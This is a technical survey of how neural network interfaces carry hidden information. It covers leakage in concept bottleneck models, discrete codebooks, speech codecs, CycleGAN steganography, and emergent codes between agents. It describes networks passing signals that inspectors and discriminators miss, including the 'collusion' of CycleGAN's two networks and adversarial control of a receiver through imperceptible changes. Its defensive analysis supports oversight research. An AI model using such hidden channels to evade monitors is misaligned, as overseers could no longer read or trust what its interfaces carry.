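total loss = joint loss + λ_int × L_int,

where L_int is the average label loss when every concept has been set to its true value. During this extra pass through the predictor, a correct answer has to come from the true concepts and whatever the residuals contain.

The link to sufficiency takes one line of algebra. Under full intervention, the predictor receives C and R. The lowest average loss it can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the label,

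H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C), the information that the residuals add about the label. The proof assumes that interventions change only the concept part and that the predictor is flexible enough to reach this minimum.

Minimising the loss doesn't guarantee localisation, since in the bird example a residual that records the name also brings L_int to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that localisation is hard to optimise directly, but hypothesises that it might emerge anyway because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. The extra pass gives the predictor the true concepts, and using them is simpler than having the encoder work out the same information again and store it in the residuals.

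One experiment supports this hypothesis well. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, picked 22 units in its second-to-last layer, and overwrote them with the true values of 22 concepts when computing L_int. After training, the network responded to corrections of those units. Without corrections, the units also predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, although training included no concept loss.

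### Twenty-two concepts and 500 free units

The paper's main test uses bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. It compares a hybrid model with 500 free units, trained using λ_int = 5, to an independently trained CBM with no free units. Espinosa Zarlenga uses the CBM as the baseline with minimal leakage.

The hybrid named the species correctly on 73.3% of the images, compared with 47.6% for the CBM. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. The hybrid also responded better to corrections. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the CBM was with all 22 concepts corrected, so it must have been using information that those concepts don't supply.

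Espinosa Zarlenga then tested whether the hybrid uses the concepts in the same way as the CBM. Both predictors are linear, so each species has one weight per unit. The test was to count, for each species, how many of the five units with the largest weights were the same in both models. The average was 4.31, compared with 4.45 for two CBMs that differed only in their random starting points. A hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the CBM, even though it had the same 22 labelled units. The pattern also held when more or fewer than five units were compared.

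The loss had similar effects on several other designs and on four more tasks. Results were worse where a correction overwrites the leaked information. On a set of animal photographs with nine of 85 concepts, jointly trained CBMs with soft values became more accurate than the independent model, but the first corrections reduced their accuracy.

From this evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leakage doesn't necessarily make a model worse by the field's usual measures. The claim that it makes a model less interpretable can't be tested until someone defines "interpretable". An explanation from an incomplete list of concepts is partial with or without free units, and the CBM without them explains no more than the hybrid does while making many more mistakes. The argument is strong for a doctor who wants an accurate diagnosis and a way to correct the model.

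### What the free units could contain

Finding hidden computation requires knowing what the free units carry. The bird experiment doesn't measure that, and neither do the two conditions for benign leakage, which concern only information about the label. If the residual in the four-bird example also recorded the brightness of the sky, and brightness were unrelated to species, every quantity in the two conditions would stay the same. The residual could carry a thousand more bits of this kind and still count as benign.

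L_int has the same gap. It rewards the residuals for carrying information about the label but doesn't penalise them for carrying anything else. The 500 free units occupy 16,000 bits, far more than the 7.6 needed to name a species, and the loss doesn't discourage the network from using the extra space.

The comparison of weights is a poor measure of how much the free units affect the answer, because a unit's effect is its weight multiplied by its value, and the free units can take values far above the concepts' maximum of 1. There can also be many more free units than concepts. Suppose that five concept units have weights of 2, and that 500 free units with values near 1 have weights of 0.1. The concepts then add at most 10 to a species' score and the free units add about 50, although the five largest weights all belong to concepts. The hybrid's response to corrections shows that its labelled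 units matter, but the overlap of 4.31 is compatible with a model in which most of the evidence for an answer comes from unlabelled units.

One of Espinosa Zarlenga's additional tasks was to sort photographs into 717 kinds of scene, with only about 20 photographs of each. To keep the free units from memorising individual training images, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off 75% of these units at random during training. Neither concept labels nor corrections would reveal a memorised image.

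The paper doesn't claim to answer this worry. It calls concerns about shortcuts (a model's reliance on accidental patterns in its training data) legitimate, but sets them aside because they affect neural networks in general. It also demands a testable definition of harm, and we can give one from an overseer's point of view. The relevant quantity is I(R;X|C), the residual counterpart of the excess information that Almudévar and colleagues define for a single unit. Two hybrids with the same accuracy and the same response to corrections could have vastly different values of I(R;X|C).

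A narrower side channel might keep much of the benefit. In the experiments with 22 concepts, hybrids with a few free units responded to corrections about as well as the independent CBM, even without the extra loss, while hybrids with 500 free units responded only with it. A designer could therefore start with very few free units and add more only while accuracy keeps rising, which would at least reduce the maximum amount of information they can carry.

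## Binary concepts and learned codebooks: what rounding removes and what it leaves

Even in a narrow side channel, each free unit occupies 32 bits. Rounding it to yes or no cuts this to one bit. In general, if a message consists of k symbols, each chosen from an alphabet of K, there are K^k different messages. The receiver can learn at most which of them arrived, so a message carries no more than

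log₂(K^k) = k log₂ K bits.

This ceiling is the interface's capacity per use. Two modules that exchange a hundred messages can pass on a hundred times as much.

### 1,024 codes for one picture

An interface limited to codebook entries can still carry a lot of information. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which compresses a picture into codes and then rebuilds it. An encoder turns a 128 by 128 pixel picture into a 32 by 32 grid of vectors. The model replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 entries in a learned codebook, and the decoder receives only those entries. Identifying one of 512 entries takes 9 bits, so the grid can carry up to 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 bits. The original picture takes up about 43 times as much space, yet the rebuilt pictures looked only slightly blurrier.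 Someone inspecting this interface would see 1,024 unlabelled whole numbers.

In a second experiment, the researchers compressed each frame from a 3D game environment into three codes, or 27 bits. The reconstructed frames kept much of the room layout and the nearby walls. The decoder had learned to generate such rooms, including their textures, so the codes were needed only to select among scenes it could already produce.

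Rounding poses a problem for training, because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the nearest entry the same and gives no hint of which way to adjust. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore copy the training signal from the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output, as if no rounding had happened. The full objective is

reconstruction loss + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²,

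where z is the encoder's vector, e is the nearest codebook entry, and sg means that training treats the bracketed term as fixed. The second term pulls the entry towards the encoder's vector, and the third pulls the vector towards the entry. This trick lets both sides of a rounded interface learn together.

The researchers also tried a smooth approximation that gradually turns into rounding. It failed when they trained from scratch, because the decoder always learned to undo the approximation and "no actual quantisation took place". The ceiling applies only when the numbers are in fact rounded.

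### Hard and autoregressive concept models

The hard CBMs of Havasi and colleagues use independent training. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the lower accuracy of this approach to the two halves being unable to communicate during training. Havasi and colleagues recovered some of the loss with their autoregressive encoder, the one that uses its own earlier predictions:

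p(c₁, …, c_k | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1}).

The table compares these models on the bird photographs and on hospital records, where the task is to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using concepts such as "severe fever".

| Model | Species correct | All 112 bird concepts correct | Warning score correct | All 22 hospital concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
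| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% | 45.9% | 38.7% |
| Soft, sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% | 47.6% | 38.7% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 82.7% | 47.9% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% | 46.6% | 38.7% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% | 48.5% | 41.0% |

The hard models also became more accurate as people corrected their concepts. The main drawback of the autoregressive version was computing time, at 173 seconds per pass through the hospital data compared with 27 for the plain hard model.

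The bird results don't isolate the effect of rounding, because the hard models had a two-layer predictor and the soft ones had a linear predictor. The hard and soft independent encoders learned from the same concept loss, so rounding can't explain why one got every concept right on 68% of images and the other on 48%. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60, which may account for much of the gap.

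Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, makes a cleaner comparison by giving all models the same image network. Species accuracy was 67.5% with soft concepts and 67.3% with hard ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy was 39.3% with soft concepts and 38.0% with hard ones. So rounding lowers accuracy only slightly when the concept list is good.

To handle incomplete concept lists, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unlabelled yes/no units, using 100 for the bird data. With this channel, their model matched the accuracy of the soft joint model. The channel can carry at most 100 bits, compared with 16,000 for the 500 free units in Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid. Users can switch it off and have a small network guess the unlabelled values from the named concepts. Havasi and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to interpret the unlabelled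 units.

The method weakens the 112-bit limit by sampling repeatedly. To classify an image, the model draws 200 lists of yes/no values from the encoder's probabilities instead of rounding each probability once, then runs the predictor on each list and averages the answers. A concept with a probability of 0.93 is a yes in about 186 of the lists, and one with 0.97 in about 194, so the lists together approximately reveal the original probabilities. They can hold 22,400 bits in total. The predictor was trained on true concepts and hasn't learned to exploit this extra information, but a module later trained on all 200 lists could. An overseer who wants to keep the 112-bit limit has to make sure that only one list passes through the interface.

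### Is a hard model free of leakage by definition?

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) round each concept once and call the resulting hard model "leakage-free". They define leakage as I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the soft concepts Ĉ add about the label Y when the hard concepts C are known.

If C stands for the encoder's own rounded outputs, a hard model can't leak under this definition, because it sends only C, and I(Y;C|C) is zero whatever those values encode. If C stands for the true concepts, a hard model can leak, because the encoder's mistakes may contain information about Y. Suppose the task is to tell odd digits from even ones, with no fours or fives in the data, and the encoder wrongly reports "is a four" for 5% of the images, all of them nines. The true value is always "no", but every "yes" now reveals an odd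 digit, which adds about 0.05 bits per image on average. A predictor trained on true concepts from ordinary digits would treat the "yes" as a real four and answer "even", while one trained on the encoder's outputs would learn to answer "odd".

Rounding makes concept accuracy a more useful check. Someone who knows the true value of a yes/no concept can learn from a rounded unit only whether the encoder made a mistake. If the encoder makes mistakes at rate e, the excess information defined by Almudévar and colleagues is at most the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. At the bird models' 3.4% error rate, this limit is 0.21 bits per unit, or about 24 bits for all 112 units. A soft unit has no such limit. The limit for rounded units depends on the error rate staying low, so it may not hold on unfamiliar images.

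Park tested hard models whose two halves had trained together, which can reward the encoder for leaking. He shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer described the pictures, and retrained the models. On CIFAR-100 the hard model's accuracy fell from 62% to 1%, the level of random guessing. A model that passes on continuous concept scores still reached 65%, about the same as with the correct labels. A likely reason for the difference is that Park's hard models also draw yes/no values from probabilities. If an encoder shifts a concept from 0.50 to 0.52, a soft predictor can read the difference directly, but in a hard model the shift changes only one drawn value in fifty. The test is good evidence that these hard models didn't pass the class through meaningless concepts, but it doesn't measure information unrelated to the class.

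### Meaningless yes/no concepts

A hard model can be free of leakage under any of these definitions and still have an interface that nobody can interpret. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with their concepts defined by random boundaries. They gave one set of predictors the concepts' true yes/no values, so the predictors had no encoder mistakes or soft values to exploit.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with true yes/no values | Accuracy with soft predictions |
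|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Five meaningless answers were enough to distinguish odd from even with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may always be a problem for such models, whatever form the concepts take.

Several yes/no answers can together approximate a soft value. Suppose an interface reports whether a bird is longer than 10 cm, longer than 11 cm, and so on up to 18 cm. Each answer is a binary concept, and together the nine answers place the bird in one of ten size ranges. Parallel boundaries like these are an inefficient code, since k of them produce only k + 1 different lists of answers. A hundred would carry at most 6.7 bits, far below the ceiling of 100 bits. This may be why accuracy hardly rose between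 50 and 100 random concepts, since most of the boundaries measured the amount of ink. More varied boundaries would probably have let more information through.

### Who decides where the boundary lies

Rounding limits the number of distinct messages, but training determines which inputs produce each one. When the encoder and receiver are trained together, training can shift the boundaries between inputs that produce different messages to suit the receiver's task.

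A layer might have two hard concepts, "black" and "grey", and a task that depends on the bird's size. Suppose one bird in ten is dark grey, and annotators marked a random half of these as black. Any rule the encoder uses to set "black" for grey birds will then match the annotations half of the time, so the concept loss doesn't favour one rule over another. But the label loss favours setting "black" to yes for large grey birds and no for small ones. When "grey" is yes, a receiver can then read the bird's size from "black". Concept accuracy is unchanged, and the layer stays within its ceiling of 2 bits.

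A heavily weighted concept loss prevents this wherever the labels are clear. It has no effect on unlabelled units or on learned codebooks, which start with no meaning.

### Codebooks between modules

In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) put a learned codebook between the modules of a network. They cut each message vector into G segments and replace every segment with the nearest of L codebook vectors. All modules share one codebook, which trains along with them. There are L^G possible messages, so a message can carry at most G log₂ L bits. In their illustration, G is 15 and L is 30, which gives a limit of about 74 bits.

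The same quantity appears in their theory of generalisation. For any fixed message, the gap between a model's average score on n training examples and its expected score on new ones is, with probability 1 − δ, at most proportional to

√((G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

G ln L is the same ceiling as before, written with natural logarithms. For continuous messages, the corresponding term grows with the length of the vector, and another term depends on how much the receiver's output shifts when the message changes slightly. A narrower code therefore leaves fewer accidental details for the receiver to rely on.

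The experiments broadly agree with this. On questions about how three objects in a picture relate, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) improved from 57% to 63% with eight segments. It reached only 58.5% with a single segment, so a code can also be too narrow. Graph networks with discrete messages scored higher at predicting movement in all eight Atari games, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in five of them.

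Liu and colleagues compare the shared codes to words, which let people talk about cats despite having different experiences of them. But their experiments measure performance, mostly on unfamiliar data, and don't establish what any code means or whether two modules use it in the same way. In the transformers, the researchers rounded messages only in the last two layers. Different parts of the input could exchange continuous vectors in any earlier layer, so they could share more than 74 bits in total.

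### What the codes turn out to contain

Discrete codes can preserve most of what a receiver needs. *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?* (2026) compared linear classifiers trained on image representations before and after conversion to discrete codes. Average scores were nearly identical, except with methods that round each number separately instead of using a learned codebook.

Speech codecs are a better test of labels because some have a declared role for each codebook. These codecs describe a short slice of sound with a code from one codebook, then describe the remaining error with a code from the next, and so on. Mimi, the codec used by the voice assistant Moshi, usually has eight codebooks of 2,048 entries each, which gives 88 bits for every 80 milliseconds of sound. Its designers trained the first codebook to imitate a speech-understanding model, and they call that codebook "semantic"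 and the other seven "acoustic".

Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026), in *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, found that this division is only approximate. The speech sound in a slice could be identified with 68% accuracy from all eight codes together, but less accurately from the first code alone, so the "acoustic" codebooks also contain information about speech sounds. In an informal listening comparison, the recording sounded much the same after the researchers replaced the first codebook's values with arbitrary numbers. This suggests that the decoder can work without the codebook that supposedly holds the content, but scrambling several codebooks at once made words unintelligible.

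Similar codecs differ in how early their codebooks reveal a speaker's traits. In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt speech from the first few codebooks of 17 codecs and ran automatic classifiers on it. They compared the classifiers' outputs with those for the original recordings, and counted the codebooks needed for agreement to reach 90% of its level with all codebooks. On average, the speaker's sex required the fewest codebooks, while age group and voice quality required many more. An overseer can't tell from a general description such as "coarse to fine" which of these traits the early codes reveal.

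Some codebook labels are more accurate than others. *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) mapped 720 recordings of 24 speakers using the codes of SpeechTokenizer, whose first codebook is also trained to imitate a speech model. Recordings by the same person barely clustered in the first codebook but clustered strongly in the fourth. This shows good separation, but it doesn't prove that the first codebook is free of speaker identity, because a two-dimensional map can miss information that a trained classifier would find. *SDP-Codec* (2026) reports such a classifier test on MSRCodec, which divides speech into streams for content, prosody (rhythm and melody) and a residual. The prosody and residual streams contained substantial information about who was speaking.

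## CycleGAN: source images hidden in translated images

An interface can also be a picture that anyone can read. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park et al., 2017) introduced CycleGAN, a method for translating one kind of image into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps. It learns from a set of photographs and a separate set of maps, with no information about which map matches which photograph.

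CycleGAN trains two translation networks, F and G, together. F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and G turns a map y into a photograph G(y). Two discriminator networks, one for maps and one for photographs, learn to tell real images from generated ones by classifying overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels. F and G learn to produce images that the discriminators classify as real.

A realistic map may still be the wrong map, since F could answer every photograph with a plausible map of somewhere else. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises differences between an image and its round trip:

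total loss = appearance losses + 10 × (average |G(F(x)) − x| + average |F(G(y)) − y|),

where |·| measures the difference pixel by pixel. The maps looked fairly convincing. When crowdworkers saw a real map beside a generated one, they picked the generated one as real in 23% of trials. Perfect imitations would score 50%, and none of the earlier methods in the comparison reached 3%.

In the translation from photograph to map and back, the map is the interface between F and G. It is meant to show features such as streets, buildings and parks, but it can hold far more information. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers of 8 bits each, or about 1.6 million bits, whether it shows a map or a photograph. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the restored photographs were often close to the originals, even though photographs contain much more detail than maps.

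### Black dots on a white roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, investigated where the detail came from. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then tested it on new photographs. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in F's map, yet G restored the dots perfectly. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph, and with other kinds of images.

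Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast of the generated maps and found a fine texture in areas that had looked blank. Real maps treated the same way lacked this texture.

They then added random noise to the maps of 50 photographs and measured how much G's output changed. The change was already near its maximum when the noise had a typical size of 3 levels on a scale of 256, too little for a person to notice. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which shifted neighbouring pixels together, had much less effect. Most of the information about the photograph must therefore have been in a faint signal that varied from pixel to pixel. G apparently relied on this signal more than on the visible map, which is mostly smooth.

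Even a very faint signal can carry a lot of information. If F could only leave each of the 196,608 numbers unchanged or move it up or down by one level, it could still send 196,608 × log₂ 3 ≈ 312,000 bits. The VQ-VAE of van den Oord and colleagues needed 9,216 bits for a recognisable picture with a quarter as many pixels.

To study the code, Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a grass field in a photograph and recorded how the map changed, then repeated this with the tree in a different spot. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Each change extended far beyond the tree, although G still drew the tree when the researchers masked out the distant pixels. But when they added the change to an unrelated map, G didn't always draw a tree and sometimes produced odd artefacts. An overseer therefore couldn't use a simple dictionary in which one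 pattern always means "tree".

In their last experiment, they wrote a message into the channel without using F. They picked a target photograph x\* and an arbitrary map, then adjusted the map's pixels step by step to reduce the difference between G(y) and x\*. The adjusted map looked the same as before, but G turned it into the chosen photograph. This worked from almost any starting map. Someone who can make tiny changes to the interface can therefore control the receiving network's output without a visible change to the map. The necessary changes got smaller as training went on, which means that G was becoming more sensitive to faint signals.

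### Why training produces a hidden signal

Many different photographs share the same correct map, because the map leaves out details such as roof colour. Suppose that half of all roofs are black (0) and half are white (255), and that maps show every building as grey (200). If F draws 200 for both, any fixed guess by G is wrong by 127.5 on average. If F draws 200 for black roofs and 201 for white ones, G can restore every roof without error. The reconstruction loss therefore trains F to encode roof colour in this way and G to decode it, and because the two networks train together, each adapts to the other.

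The appearance loss discourages the code only if the discriminator detects it. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, point out that detection is hard because the discriminator is never given a real and a generated version of the same content. It has to learn what maps look like in general, so a roof with a pixel value of 201 looks much like any other roof.

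Nor does the training objective require the visible part of the map to mean what it should. CycleGAN has no counterpart to the concept loss, because there is no correct map to compare with F's output. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that this leaves room for many equally good solutions. Suppose that F and G have zero loss, and that φ rearranges the photographs without changing how common each one is. For example, φ could flip every photograph left to right, in a collection where mirror images are equally common. Now replace F(x) with F(φ(x)) and G(y) with φ⁻¹(G(y)). The new round trip is

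φ⁻¹(G(F(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x.

The loss is still zero, but every map now shows the mirrored scene. Moriakov and colleagues also found that networks can learn unwanted rearrangements in practice. Zhu and colleagues had seen a similar failure in which CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings in street scenes. In a street scene from a video game, Bashkirova and colleagues found that the model had labelled a car as part building and part tree but still restored it perfectly from the hidden signal.

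CycleGAN can hide information even when the visible image has room for everything needed to reconstruct the source. Bashkirova and colleagues trained it to replace one computer-generated actor with another performing the same actions against the same background, so each image had exactly one correct translation, and the hidden signal still appeared. Training with noise made the reconstruction much less sensitive to small disturbances and reduced the translation error by about a third, so hiding information had also made the visible translations worse.

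*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, describes CycleGAN's hidden signal as collusion. The term fits because two networks, F and G, pass information that the network checking their output doesn't detect. But no part of the system intends to deceive. Training F and G to reduce their error is enough to produce an interface that looks correct while carrying hidden information.

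### When the hidden message overrides an instruction

Hidden information can also change how the receiving network responds to commands. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) studied StarGAN, a network that edits photographs of faces on instructions such as "add eyeglasses". During training, the same network has to undo its own edits. When it added glasses, the face's wrinkles and moles were no longer visible in the edited picture, but nearly all of them came back when it removed the glasses.

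Gao and colleagues then gave StarGAN an edited face with an instruction other than the one that would undo the edit. The network tended to return the original face regardless of the instruction. This is worse than what happens in soft concept models, where a correction deletes useful information, because the hidden message still determines much of the output after a person changes the visible request.

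### Filtering microscopy images

The mismatch between visible and hidden content causes a practical problem in microscopy. Biologists use neural networks to find cell nuclei in images, but marking nuclei by hand to train these networks is slow. CycleGAN can generate training data by turning a mask, a simple drawing of where each nucleus should be, into a realistic microscopy image.

*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) shows a severe failure of this method. The generated image contained only one visible nucleus, yet the return network recovered almost the entire mask, which had many nuclei. The discriminator was unlikely to reject the image, because a microscopy image with few nuclei is still realistic. A network trained on such image-mask pairs would learn to predict nuclei that aren't in the image.

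Their remedy uses the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad and smooth to very fine. They removed the half of the patterns with the highest frequencies and converted the rest back into an image. During training, only the network that reconstructs the mask received this filtered copy. The discriminator still received the full image, so the generated images could keep their fine detail.

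To measure the effect, they trained a separate segmentation network, which outlines individual nuclei, on each set of generated images and tested it on real ones. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of reported nuclei that are real with the share of real nuclei found. An outline counts as correct if its overlap with the true outline is at least 50% of the area the two cover together, or 75% in the stricter test.

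| CycleGAN version | F1 at 50% overlap | F1 at 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| High frequencies removed | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Noise removed by a neural network | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Random noise added | 50.3 | 44.5 |

At 75% overlap, the filter raised the share of reported nuclei that were correct from 49.9% to 85.6%. Results with added noise varied widely across the three training runs. On a second, more uniform set of images, the filter raised F1 from 92.1 to 94.1 at 50% overlap and from 77.3 to 85.7 at 75%, but these gains are less certain because the scores varied so much between runs.

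Even with the filter, the generated images didn't fully match their original masks, so Utz and colleagues paired each image with the mask that the return network had recovered from it. These recovered masks closely matched the visible nuclei, which means the return network now relied on what a person could see.

A filter also blocks only the kind of signal it was designed to block. Slight changes in a nucleus's brightness or position could pass through this filter. Utz and colleagues saw no hidden signal in the filtered model's output, but they only compared images with recovered masks, and this comparison would not reveal information unrelated to the mask. Gao and colleagues had tried flipping, rotating, shifting and recolouring the edited faces during training, but the network still hid details. Adding noise helped somewhat but reduced image quality.

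### Measuring how much the reconstruction depends on hidden details

Bashkirova and colleagues tested this dependence by reducing each translated image to its stated content. For the video-game scenes, F draws a label map in which each colour stands for a type of object, such as road or car. They replaced each pixel's colour with the nearest one in the official palette, gave the cleaned map to G, and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. An increase near zero would mean that G had relied only on the official colours.

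They compared the ordinary CycleGAN with two defences. One added noise to the map during training. The other used an extra discriminator that received each original photograph together with its reconstruction and predicted which was fake.

| Training method | Increase in error, game scenes | Increase in error, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| With noise | 9.2 | 12.3 |
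| With the extra discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 |

Both defences helped, but neither removed the dependence. With the extra discriminator, the model still hid road markings. Part of the improvement may come from a smaller weight on the reconstruction loss, which the researchers used in every defended model except the one trained with noise on aerial photographs. That model therefore offers the cleanest comparison, and noise cut its increase in error by a little under half.

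### Giving the missing details their own channel

Another approach reduces the pressure to hide information. *CycleGAN with Better Cycles* (2024) argues that it is unreasonable to demand the exact original pixels when translation loses information. It gradually shifts the reconstruction loss towards general structure, while keeping some weight on individual pixels so that the network doesn't invent background objects.

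Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map a fourth channel, in addition to its three colour channels, where F could store the details that a map can't show. Similarly, the model in *Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) computes a separate code for the information missing from the translated image and passes both the image and the code to the return network. Like the free units in a hybrid concept model, this code is an unlabelled side channel.

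*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made such a channel easier to inspect. When the model turns a map into a photograph, a small network scores each feature at each position by whether it has a counterpart in photographs. Place names, for example, have none. The model builds the photograph only from features with a counterpart and sends the rest directly to the network that restores the map. It also adds faint noise to the photograph to destroy any hidden signal. A penalty keeps the side channel sparse. Without the penalty, the generated maps became much less realistic because the network could send everything through the side channel.

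The separate channel also made translations more accurate. Ordinary CycleGAN may draw highways that don't exist, because its discriminator was trained on real maps, which often contain them. During training, StegoGAN's map-drawing network receives the highways through the side channel, which makes it less likely to add false ones. In tests on aerial photographs without highways, it drew none, no matter how common highways were in the training maps. On scans of healthy brains, the share of pixels falsely showing a tumour fell from 21.9 per 10,000 with CycleGAN to 1.1 with StegoGAN.

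The scores also let a person see roughly what went through the side channel. In the version Wu and colleagues used for their main results, the marked areas covered 81% of the pixels in place names, but only about a quarter of the marked pixels were text.

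## Referential games: agents that settle on their own meanings

In CycleGAN, people chose what the visible map should mean, and the networks hid other information in it. Other interfaces start with no meaning. The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case, a signalling game, in *Convention* (1969). A sender observes the state of the world and picks a signal. A receiver gets only the signal and picks an action, and both win if the action suits the state. With three states and three signals, there are six ways to assign each state its own signal. With ten of each, there are over 3.6 million. Every assignment earns the same reward if both players follow it, so a signal's meaning depends only on which assignment they settle on.

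In a referential game, the sender describes an object and the receiver tries to pick it out. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, survey versions in which the sender and receiver are neural networks, usually called agents. In a typical game, the sender gets two photographs, one marked as the target, and sends one symbol from a fixed list. The receiver gets the symbol and the two photographs in random order, and picks one. Training makes the agents' choices more likely if they led the receiver to pick the target. If the message were a list of real numbers, error signals could pass directly from the receiver back to the sender, and Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the two agents would then amount to a single large network.

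### Photographs and pure noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) tested whether agents trained on photographs develop a word for each kind of object. They used photographs of 463 kinds of object and gave the agents a list of 100 symbols. The agents received each photograph as 4,096 numbers computed by an image-recognition network. In the same-image game, both agents got the same two photographs. In the different-image game, they got different photographs of the same two kinds of object, such as two beavers, which was meant to push them towards naming the object.

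The researchers then tested the agents on pairs of random vectors, which depict nothing. The table shows the share of games the agents won. Guessing would win 50%.

| Training game | Tested on same images | Tested on different images | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The symbols can't have depended on recognising a beaver, since the agents did almost as well with no objects to recognise. Bouchacourt and Baroni conjecture that the agents compared low-level properties of the two inputs. When they swapped which noise vector was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of pairs, as it would if the symbols meant something like "the brighter one". This only weakly supports the conjecture, because a sender that used 100 symbols equally often to name single inputs would also switch about 99% of the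 time.

The agents' internal representations had changed too. The researchers measured how similar each agent's representations were for every pair of photographs, then correlated these similarities between agents. In the same-image game, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98, but each agent's had a correlation of only 0.33 with those in the original input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender. For photographs of a cabin and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

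Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same drift with a newer image network and tried to prevent it. They added a penalty to the training loss,

(1 − r_SR) + (1 − r_SI) + (1 − r_RI),

where each r is the correlation just described, between sender and receiver, sender and input, or receiver and input. The agents' representations stayed close to the input, and they won about as often as before. But they could still communicate about noise at rates above chance. Nor did they get better at distinguishing pictures such as a tree smashed into a car and a car smashed into a tree. The penalty keeps the sender's whole representation faithful to the picture, but it doesn't control which part of that representation the message reports.

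### Codes that combine symbols, and codes that don't

Agents may also ignore much of an object even when it has only a few features. In *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not* (Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues, 2019), each object had five features with four possible values each, and the sender had 1,100 symbols, enough to name every object. The agents used only about 50 symbols for 1,005 objects and still picked the right object out of two 98.6% of the time. The symbols mostly described three of the five features, and which three varied arbitrarily between training runs, so a code worked out for one pair of agents might not hold for another pair trained in the same way.

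People can describe a new object by combining words they already know, such as "red" and "square". A code that works like this is called compositional, and would be much easier for an overseer to learn. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for such codes in a game with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. An answerer agent gets an object, and a questioner agent has to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. Each agent sends one symbol in each of two rounds.

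In every version of the game, the agents learned to answer perfectly about the objects they had trained on, but their accuracy on new combinations of attributes varied widely. The table also gives the two answers' combined capacity.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer has memory | Capacity of the answers | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 12 bits | 25.6% |
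| 3 | 12 | yes | 7.2 bits | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 4 bits | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a two-symbol code for the whole object. Twelve symbols were exactly enough to give every colour, style and shape its own word, but the agents instead made the meaning of the second answer depend on the first. The agents developed a compositional code only in the last version, where a given answer to "colour?" always meant the same colour.

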